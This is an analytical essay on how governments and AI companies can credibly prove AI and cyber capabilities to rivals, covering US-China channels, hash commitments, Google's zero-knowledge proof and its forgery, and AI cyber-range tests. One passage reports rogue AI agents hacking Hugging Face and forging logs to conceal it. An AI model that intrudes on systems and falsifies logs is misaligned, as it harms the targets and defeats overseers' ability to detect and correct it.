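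President Biden made a more precise demand at a summit in Geneva in June 2021, when he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to cyberattack. The list met Schelling's requirement that a threat make clear what counts as compliance. But Biden described it to reporters the same day, so Putin could not have complied without appearing to obey him. Biden also said Putin knew that the United States had significant cyber capabilities but did not know exactly what they were, so he was relying on what Putin already believed about them.

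The results were mixed. In September 2021 a ransomware gang called BlackMatter attacked a farm cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture was on the list. The same month, the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no indication of a Russian crackdown on such gangs. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, at the United States' request. Criminals do not always act on government orders, so neither the attack nor the arrests are strong evidence of whether Putin believed the warning.

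American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in December 2024 to discuss cyber issues. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the Chinese side had made an indirect and somewhat ambiguous remark there about intrusions into American infrastructure. The Americans took the remark as an admission that Beijing was behind the intrusions and as a warning about American support for Taiwan. China has publicly denied responsibility for the campaign, which American officials call Volt Typhoon.

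This is closer to a private demonstration on the rival's own systems than the warnings to Putin were. American agencies had already found the intruders and had announced in February 2024 that some had kept their access for at least five years, so the Chinese officials did not need to prove that China could get in. If the Americans understood them correctly, the officials conveyed who had put the code there and what might lead China to use it, neither of which could be established from the code itself.

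It was still an unusual demonstration. The hackers had worked hard to stay hidden, so Beijing may have been trying to benefit from an operation that the United States had already exposed. American agencies had been telling companies how to find and remove the intruders for most of a year, which reduced the harm China could threaten through these intrusions. The warning also stayed private for only about four months.

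### The US–China channel of 2026

Earlier in 2024, a large American delegation had gone to Switzerland for separate talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but that it had not seemed very interested.

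Both governments became more interested after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety after a summit in Beijing in May. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing hoped to reopen the question of American controls on advanced chips.

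After the two presidents met again in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Such a channel seems best suited to messages about accidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether the American government had sent them. An American denial would prove little by itself, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. But the Americans could also share the agents' addresses, methods and known targets, which would help China stop them. A deliberate attacker would not want to reveal this information, so sharing it would support the denial.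 The message would be even more convincing if it arrived before China had noticed the intrusion.

Warnings about capability would be harder to pass on. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. If Washington described a dangerous new model and then proposed limits on such models, Beijing might take the description as part of the bargaining. China also has reason to understate its capabilities, because it has obtained better terms in past negotiations with the United States by claiming to be behind. If it said its models could not yet do something, it might be telling the truth or feigning weakness.

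Some Americans also value the talks as a source of intelligence. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience that dialogue helps the United States see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read such remarks have a reason to say as little as possible. They would probably be more willing to receive details of a flaw in their own systems than to explain what their models can do.

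Much also depends on who uses the channel. Katagiri and Min warn that when talks begin at a higher level, they are less likely to stay private and leaders are more likely to posture. A line between technical staff would avoid some of this, and the staff could check evidence that a president could not. In the United States, much of that evidence would belong to companies. To warn Beijing about a model, the government might first have to persuade the company that built it to share its test results, and the company might fear that the results would help its Chinese competitors.

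## Proving possession without giving away the method

If Washington sent Beijing test results to prove what an American model could do, the results might also help China build a similar model or defend against the American one. Cryptography offers some ways to avoid this. The model's owner can publish the answer to a problem that only a capable actor could solve, seal a document now and open it later, or prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret. The owner can also let in an outsider whom both sides trust.

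### Answers that anyone can check

Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 is harder. RSA, the encryption system that protects much of online banking and the web, relies on the same difference in difficulty for numbers hundreds of digits long. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a public challenge. Anyone who posts a factor of one of them proves that they found it, and a reader can check it with a single division.

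Two of these numbers were factored in September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on social media and wrote that it "divides RSA-260". RSA-896, which is slightly larger (RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits), was factored sixteen days later. Only RSA-896 was factored with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips.

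Lu's answer revealed little about his method. He joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* supposed that he had tried random primes until one worked. That cannot be right, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. The magazine also reported that he had seemingly used no AI. On 9 September Lu published the details, which Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises. He had run a well-known algorithm on graphics chips for the equivalent of about 4,900 chip-days, which cost about $414,000. Cognition's AI coding agents had helped write and tune the software.

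The factors alone could not show whether Lu had a new algorithm or a large budget, or whether AI had played any part. A rival would need to know this to judge what the AI system can do, rather than what its owner can do by any means. Factoring RSA-260 is also weak evidence that Lu could factor the 2,048-bit keys in everyday use. With the standard factoring algorithm, factoring one of those is estimated to take very roughly 100 billion times as much work.

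A laboratory could prove that it can break RSA-2048 by publishing a 309-digit factor of the challenge number of that size. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory could produce one. Elon Musk said he had heard it from several people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Nobody posted a factor. The Anthropic paper at the centre of the excitement came out on 30 November and did not concern RSA, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reported. The lack of a factor was weak evidence that no laboratory had the ability, because a laboratory that could break RSA-2048 would have had good reason to keep quiet. Proof would have sent banks and governments rushing to replace RSA.

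A private version of the challenge would cause less commotion. The rival multiplies two newly generated primes, keeps the primes secret and sends the owner the product. If the owner returns the right primes, the rival knows that the owner can break a key of that size and did not buy the answer or have it ready beforehand. The exchange would not convince anyone else, because the rival could have given the owner the primes. The rival also learns that its own keys are unsafe, but replacing encryption across a whole government takes years.

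Many code-breaking results do not produce an answer as easy to check as a prime factor. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts two that Anthropic announced in July. One was a full attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and it ran in a few hours against a weakened version. Anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered keys and signed messages. An owner that wanted to keep the code secret could instead sign messages chosen by the rival. The other result only sped up an attack on AES, a widely used cipher, so there was no forged message to show. A machine-checkable proof can help in such cases, but it discloses the method, and human experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the owner's claim.

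### Sealing a document now and opening it later

A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the document from its fingerprint or find a second document with the same fingerprint. An owner can write down what it knows, publish the fingerprint and keep the document secret. When it releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the text has not changed. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

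Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Mythos in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found, so describing the rest would have been irresponsible. They instead published 15 hashes of documents describing flaws in targets including web browsers, the Linux kernel, a smartphone lock screen and cryptography libraries. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

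In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues conceded that the sealed files "could be empty". A bluffer can fingerprint a blank page as easily as an owner can fingerprint a working attack, so an unopened commitment has a likelihood ratio of 1. The promise to open it is stronger evidence, because a bluffer would have to miss the deadline in public. But readers can't tell a bluffer from an honest owner until the document is opened, which may take up to four and a half months. The opened document then proves priority, meaning that the owner already had it when the fingerprint appeared.

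By May, Anthropic (2026) had set up a public ledger of commitments, along with running totals of what its models had found. The November totals below come from Anthropic's update of the same page and cover all Claude models, whereas the May totals cover only Mythos.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
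| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The ledger held 7,349 entries by November. Until Anthropic reports a flaw, its entry shows only the fingerprint and a date. After the report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic adds the software's name. It also releases the sealed text, which includes the flaw's location and the steps for reproducing it, so that readers can check the text against the fingerprint.

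The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints. In May Anthropic wrote that the ledger made it possible to prove a finding's commitment date. By November Anthropic explained on the page that the dates came from its own records and could be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. An outsider can be sure of a date only if someone other than Anthropic kept a copy. Alan Coopersmith did this for the totals when he quoted them on a public mailing list in May (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and a rival could do it for the fingerprints by downloading the ledger every day.

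A less scrupulous owner could commit to a thousand guesses and open only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a fingerprint. It marks abandoned entries as withdrawn or duplicate (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). But it does not reveal the contents of entries it withdrew before opening, so a sceptic should count the withdrawals.

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that Anthropic had opened only 27 findings and that ten others had passed the company's 90-day limit, with 168 more due within a month. Anthropic's policy allowed extensions, so lateness did not prove that the files were empty, but it did weaken the deadline, the one feature that separates an honest owner from a bluffer. Garrity also found cases where a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. Somebody else had probably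 found the same flaw first, in which case Anthropic did know about it but was not alone in knowing.

A fingerprint hides a document only if the document is hard to guess, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely guesses until one matches. On 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained an early copy of Anthropic's paper, posted a fingerprint of its title so that he could later prove he had seen it. Less than an hour later Michael Debono posted a title with the same fingerprint and thanked Google's Gemini model for its help. Kobeissi could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before computing the fingerprint.

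With some cooperation from the rival, commitments could also help an owner show that it has more than one flaw. Suppose the owner publishes fingerprints of 100 files and lets the rival choose ten to open. If half the files were empty, the chance that all ten would contain real flaws is about 1 in 1,700. The owner gives up ten flaws to show that most of the other 90 files are real. The rival must choose which files to open, because a bluffer with only ten flaws could pick those ten itself. Simply handing over one flaw would leave the rival guessing whether there are others. The rival will still patch the ten flaws it sees, and might find some of the others while doing so.

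### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a rival without showing it the document. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a toy example, in which a program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The program's user can prove that it ran correctly, and a reader who checks the proof learns that the numbers add up to 5 but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program instead tests a secret design, the proof shows that the user has a design that passes the test.

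In March 2026 Google applied this to a way of breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. The attack would run a circuit, a fixed sequence of operations on quantum bits (qubits), on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two circuits that need far fewer resources than earlier ones. One needed at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. The other needed at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either in minutes, a nearly twentyfold reduction in size.

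Google wanted the owners of cryptocurrencies to believe these figures and switch to safer encryption, but did not want to hand attackers the circuits. It also worried that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in the currencies. The company consulted the US government and published a proof in place of the circuits, as Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained. It worked as follows:

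1. Google designed a secret circuit for point addition, the most expensive step in the attack, which the full attack performs 28 times.
2. It wrote a public program that simulates such a circuit on an ordinary computer and counts its qubits and gates. This is possible because the circuit uses only a restricted set of operations.
3. The program computed 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own code, so Google could not pick inputs that it knew would work.
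4. The program ran the circuit on every input and would have stopped at the first wrong answer.
5. A second piece of software produced a short proof that the program had run to the end on some circuit within the stated limits. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Google could have slightly altered a faulty circuit to get new test inputs and tried again, but no computer could make enough attempts for this to work.

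The proof covered less than the headline claim. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that it dealt only with point addition. Readers had to rely on standard published techniques for the rest of the attack, and on assumptions about hardware for the estimate of physical qubits. The proof system also relies on elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break, so the proof can be trusted only until someone builds such a computer.

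Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof. Google's checking program did not make sure that the secret circuit's instructions were valid. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found that an invalid instruction could perform a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. A second bug let Ryan reset a qubit to zero at will, which a real quantum circuit cannot do in this way. The forged circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but the program counted none. The forged proof passed Google's verification, and nobody could have told from the proof that it was false. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

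The forgery shows that the weak point is the checking program. On the mathematics alone, the proof would have an enormous likelihood ratio. But if a bluffer has even a 1 per cent chance of knowing and exploiting an undiscovered bug in the checker, the ratio cannot exceed 100. A ratio of 100 would still raise a rival's belief from 20 to 96 per cent, about as much as actual use did in the earlier worked example. A rival should be more careful when the sender claims to have an AI system that finds software flaws, because such a system could also find one in the checker.

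### How the secret came out

The circuits stayed secret for about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that used nearly as few qubits as Google's and fewer gates. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the two sets of circuits, and the table adds the forgery to that comparison.

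| Circuit for point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that he had wanted to publish the circuits in the ordinary way and accepted the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise. The team did not expect the secret to last the year. The circuits relied mainly on a more efficient way to multiply, which the team had already described four months earlier in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and worked out the rest.

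Gidney thinks such secrets would leak even without a published clue. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing the extra attention makes a large difference. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Brodie had similarly argued that a weapon's existence is often the most important secret about it. Criminals and foreign governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly."

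His conclusion suits a company that wants the public to prepare for a distant danger, but two months of secrecy might be plenty for a government trying to convince a rival during a crisis. The proof also worked as evidence, since Schrottenloher's circuits showed that the performance Google had claimed was achievable. But Google's rivals had to rely on published papers and their own ingenuity. With AI systems that can search for a solution around the clock, the next such secret may not last two months.

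An owner could in principle use the same method to prove that it knows of a flaw in a rival's program. It would run a copy of the program inside the proof system and show that a secret input makes the program grant administrator rights, for example. Babbush and colleagues note that earlier researchers had mostly demonstrated such proofs on known flaws. The proof would have to reveal which program is flawed and what the flaw allows. A rival with its own flaw-finding system could then search that program and might find the flaw within days.

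### Inspectors and the warhead problem

Where no proof is available, a rival may accept the word of somebody who has seen the evidence. The auditors who examined the Homing Overlay tests could use the Army's records to establish facts that no Soviet observer could have learned from outside. Anthropic's ledger also relies on inspectors. The fingerprints do not reveal what is in the files, but six outside security firms reproduce some of the findings and judge whether they are real. The firms work for Anthropic, and they did not check the 3,225 findings that it had sent straight to maintainers by November. Patches are better evidence, as Anthropic says, because a maintainer has no reason to repair a flaw that does not exist.

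The owner must trust the inspector to keep the secret, and the rival must trust the same inspector to tell the truth. Suppose an honest inspector would certify 95 per cent of real capabilities and wrongly certify 5 per cent of false ones. Certification would then have a likelihood ratio of 19, enough to raise a rival's belief that the capability is real from 20 per cent to 83 per cent. If the rival thinks there is a one in four chance that the inspector will certify whatever the owner wants, the ratio falls to about 3.3 and its belief rises to only 46 per cent.

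Independent judges are hard to find in a small field. Freedom Bunker reported that 21 leading cryptographers formed a group during the rumours of November 2026 to advise on how to disclose a broken code. One of them, Dan Boneh of Stanford, also co-wrote Google's quantum paper. Having worked on the problem may make him a better judge of somebody else's claim, but a Chinese official might hesitate to take the word of American academics about an American laboratory.

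Arms control has a similar problem. If a state promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that it is not dismantling dummies. They could find out by looking inside a warhead, but they would also learn how to build one. An electronic device could take the measurements and display only a green or red light, but both sides would have to trust it. The state fears that the device stores secret data, and the inspectors fear that the state has rigged it.

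In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof in the journal *Nature*. The inspectors need a reference warhead, which they might pick at random from a deployed missile. They compare it with the object the host wants to dismantle by firing neutrons through each and counting how many reach the detectors on the far side.

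Inspectors could normally work out the warhead's design from those counts, so the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand. Suppose the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 650 to another. The host loads the first with 700 and the second with 350, so both finish at 1,000. If the object is genuine, every detector reads about 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape or materials. If the host has removed or replaced material, some readings will be too high or too low.

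A dishonest host might load the detectors to suit a dummy instead. The inspectors guard against this by asking for two sets and randomly choosing which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. A set tuned to the dummy has an even chance of being placed behind the real warhead, where it gives the wrong readings. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is less than 1 in 1,000. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and their system could tell different arrangements apart.

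The method works because inspectors have a genuine warhead for comparison and a physical object to measure. A new AI capability usually has no such reference. An inspector can still bring a new problem to the owner's premises, watch the system solve it and report only the result. This would show more than a fingerprint does, without revealing as much as the code would. But the owner can easily copy software, so an inspector who sees one copy can't tell how many others exist.

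### What these proofs leave open

A rival that accepts the proof still has to judge whether the capability would work against a defended target. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos built working attacks on the Firefox browser's code 181 times in one test, but the test left out the sandbox that confines such attacks in the real browser. Mythos also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's other defences kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. A report's fingerprint would not show whether the report describes one of these flaws or one that gives an attacker full control. Even a zero-knowledge proof that an attack works against a copy of a program would not show that the attack can get past the firewalls and staff of a real network.

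The number of flaws an owner holds is almost as hard to establish. The ten opened fingerprints in the earlier example would suggest how many flaws the owner had when it sealed the list, but not how many of them the rival had since patched or how many others the owner had left off. Owners can also miscount. Anthropic reported fewer disclosures in its November update than in its October one because it had discovered that many of its findings duplicated one another.

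A factor, an opened file or an inspector's report also cannot show whether the owner of a capability would use it to attack. Some ways of proving a capability suggest restraint. Anthropic, for example, makes its claims credible by reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, which a government planning to exploit those flaws would not do.

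## Which AI capabilities can be shown convincingly and which cannot

A prime factor, a software flaw and a quantum circuit each fit in a file, so their owner can seal them, reveal them or prove facts about them. An AI system that helps generals plan a campaign or speeds up weapons research produces nothing so compact. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) draws on dozens of interviews and consultations with experts. One of them, Joe Burton of the New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science, said that nuclear deterrence worked because "we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". He doubted that an AI capability would deter much if nobody could demonstrate what it looked like.

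Richard Pinch, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, feared that demonstrating too much would mean "educating the adversary" about what to watch for. When the European Union used AI to intercept more people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending out false mobile phone data to mislead it. Wilner and colleagues called for research into an AI equivalent of openly testing a nuclear or anti-satellite weapon, one that would show strength without undermining the technology.

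Such tests now exist for some capabilities, but critics have given several reasons why AI is hard to demonstrate. How much each reason matters depends on the capability.

### No object to inspect

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, because other capabilities run on it. A military parade can show a bomber but not the software that picks its targets. Lonergan adds that AI is opaque, both because even the engineers who build a model struggle to explain why it produced a particular answer and because companies keep their models and training data secret. She thinks this opacity and the incentives for secrecy make it especially hard to signal AI capabilities by revealing or brandishing them.

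Even an inspector who saw the model might not know what its owner could do with it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that the same computing power can run climate models or military simulations, and that an army could turn a customer-service model into one that analyses intelligence.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that rivals can see data centres and their power sources, and that an agreement could oblige operators to produce logs of how they use them. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models. American analysts might also overestimate China's progress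 if they saw it stockpiling advanced chips when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Companies have better figures, but these can also mislead. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI published a measure in November 2026 of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, lower than o1.

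These difficulties mostly arise when a rival is trying to discover something its opponent wants to hide. AI Frontiers describes this situation, since the deterrence scheme it criticises requires states to notice each other's progress in time to sabotage it. An owner that wants its rival to know about a capability can share output that the rival can check without seeing the model, just as readers could check Lu's factor of RSA-260 without seeing his computers. Poor visibility still makes signalling harder, because the rival has little independent information to compare with the owner's claims.

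### One success and the failures around it

An owner chooses what to demonstrate, so it will choose something that works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. thezvi's post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* gives the results for an early version of Mythos. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human at least 16 hours. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the tasks had to be shorter than four hours, and for 99 per cent, shorter than five minutes. There are some quick tasks that every model fails, which explains part of the drop. A film of Mythos finishing a two-day job would have been genuine, but a rival would have learned almost nothing from it about how often the model failed.

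Repeating a test gives the rival a better idea of how reliably the model succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, because a model that succeeds half the time would still have about a 17 per cent chance of three or fewer successes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

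In December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder network in all 12 of its attempts. A model that succeeded only three times in four would succeed in all 12 attempts about 3 per cent of the time. Repetition can therefore establish reliability with fairly few attempts, at least on the test that the evaluators repeat.

The reliability a capability needs depends on what its owner threatens to do with it. A hacking system that succeeds three times in ten has about a 97 per cent chance of getting into at least one of ten targets, if the attempts are independent. A system that judges whether a missile warning is real has to be right nearly every time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it errs less than once in a thousand warnings, its owner would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row, on warnings like those in a real crisis.

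### Human help and hidden attempts

The mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results in his field as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Early that year, a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a success rate of only 1 or 2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The successes had grown by August, when Tao wrote *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), but he complained that announcements often still left out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power used.

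Hidden attempts can make a demonstration nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a strong system solves a type of problem 50 per cent of the time and a weak one 2 per cent of the time. If each gets one attempt in front of witnesses, a success favours the strong system by a likelihood ratio of 25. If each owner can make 100 attempts in private and announce only a success, the strong system is almost certain to produce one and the weak system has an 87 per cent chance. The ratio falls to about 1.15, which is lower than the ratio for the bare private claim in the earlier example.

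Mathematicians have developed a way of testing AI systems that makes hidden human help unlikely. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) published ten research problems that its organisers had solved but never posted online, together with encrypted answers. Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify that the AI had worked alone. For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves on servers they controlled. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without further human input. Expert referees then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. At least one of the four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

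A government could not simply copy this arrangement. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems that ran on publicly available models, but the owner of a secret model would have to let its rival's representatives run it or watch it run. The people who set the problems also have information to protect. The organisers would not show their candidate problems to any AI service that might keep a copy, so they left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary tests. A rival that posed a real military problem would reveal what it was worried about, so it would do better to invent one of similar difficulty.

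For some purposes, the rival doesn't need to know whether the model or the laboratory's engineers did the work. If they break into a network together, the network is still vulnerable. The distinction matters when the threat depends on scale, because an owner can run thousands of copies of a model but cannot copy its best engineers. The rival could then test whether the model did the work by asking for fifty answers in a day instead of one in a month.

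### Practice targets and defended ones

In April AISI would not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The Last Ones had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the harder network that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with endpoint protection and a separate workstation for administrators. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no attack route planted by its designers.

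AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time, so the test could distinguish a capable model from a less capable one.

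This may be the closest yet to the open test that Wilner and colleagues wanted. Outsiders built the target and ran the attack, and a report on such a test can give the result and the general approach without revealing a way into any real network. But Zero Energy was easier than a defended network in important ways. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, although they had no passwords.

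Models may do worse still outside a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models reliably complete in messy everyday research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Attacking an unfamiliar network is also messy, so benchmarks may overstate what models can do there too.

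However, AISI said that its results showed only the models' minimum capabilities. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the attack could improve the results. Real networks are also often worse defended than Zero Energy, as the National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, though he did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

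This may be enough to worry a government under threat, even if it doubts that the model can defeat its best-defended ministry, because it also has hundreds of weaker power companies and hospitals to protect. If it remains sceptical, it could build a copy of one of its own networks and invite the model's owner to attack it. That would give much better evidence than a foreign test, but would also show the owner how the real network works.

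### A lead of a few months

Rivals may soon match any capability an owner demonstrates. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the leading American models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two open models it tested, both Chinese, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not know whether open models would match the larger jump Mythos made in April. But by December Haigh expected models comparable to Astra to be freely available during 2027.

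A rival that expects to catch up in six months has a reason to stall. It might call off an attack planned for next week, because it can reconsider later, but it is less likely to dismantle a research programme, because that concession would outlast its opponent's lead.

But catching up does not always remove the threat. The first Soviet atomic bomb allowed Moscow to retaliate against an American nuclear attack but not to stop one, whereas a rival that builds its own flaw-finding system can use it to repair its software. That AI leads are short is therefore a serious objection for capabilities that also help the defender, but a weaker one for others.

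### Companies that speak for themselves

American AI companies sell the models they describe as dangerous. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning the race, so the numbers come from those who profit from them. The suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing is common enough that employees try to answer it in advance. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone and added that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

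Companies sometimes publish things that may hurt them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company's text-prediction figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. But the figures also showed that its newest models had improved a great deal, so a company that only wanted to impress might have published them too. Tests by outsiders such as AISI are more persuasive. A Chinese official might still suspect AISI of favouring an ally's companies, although it also reported that Chinese models were closing the gap.

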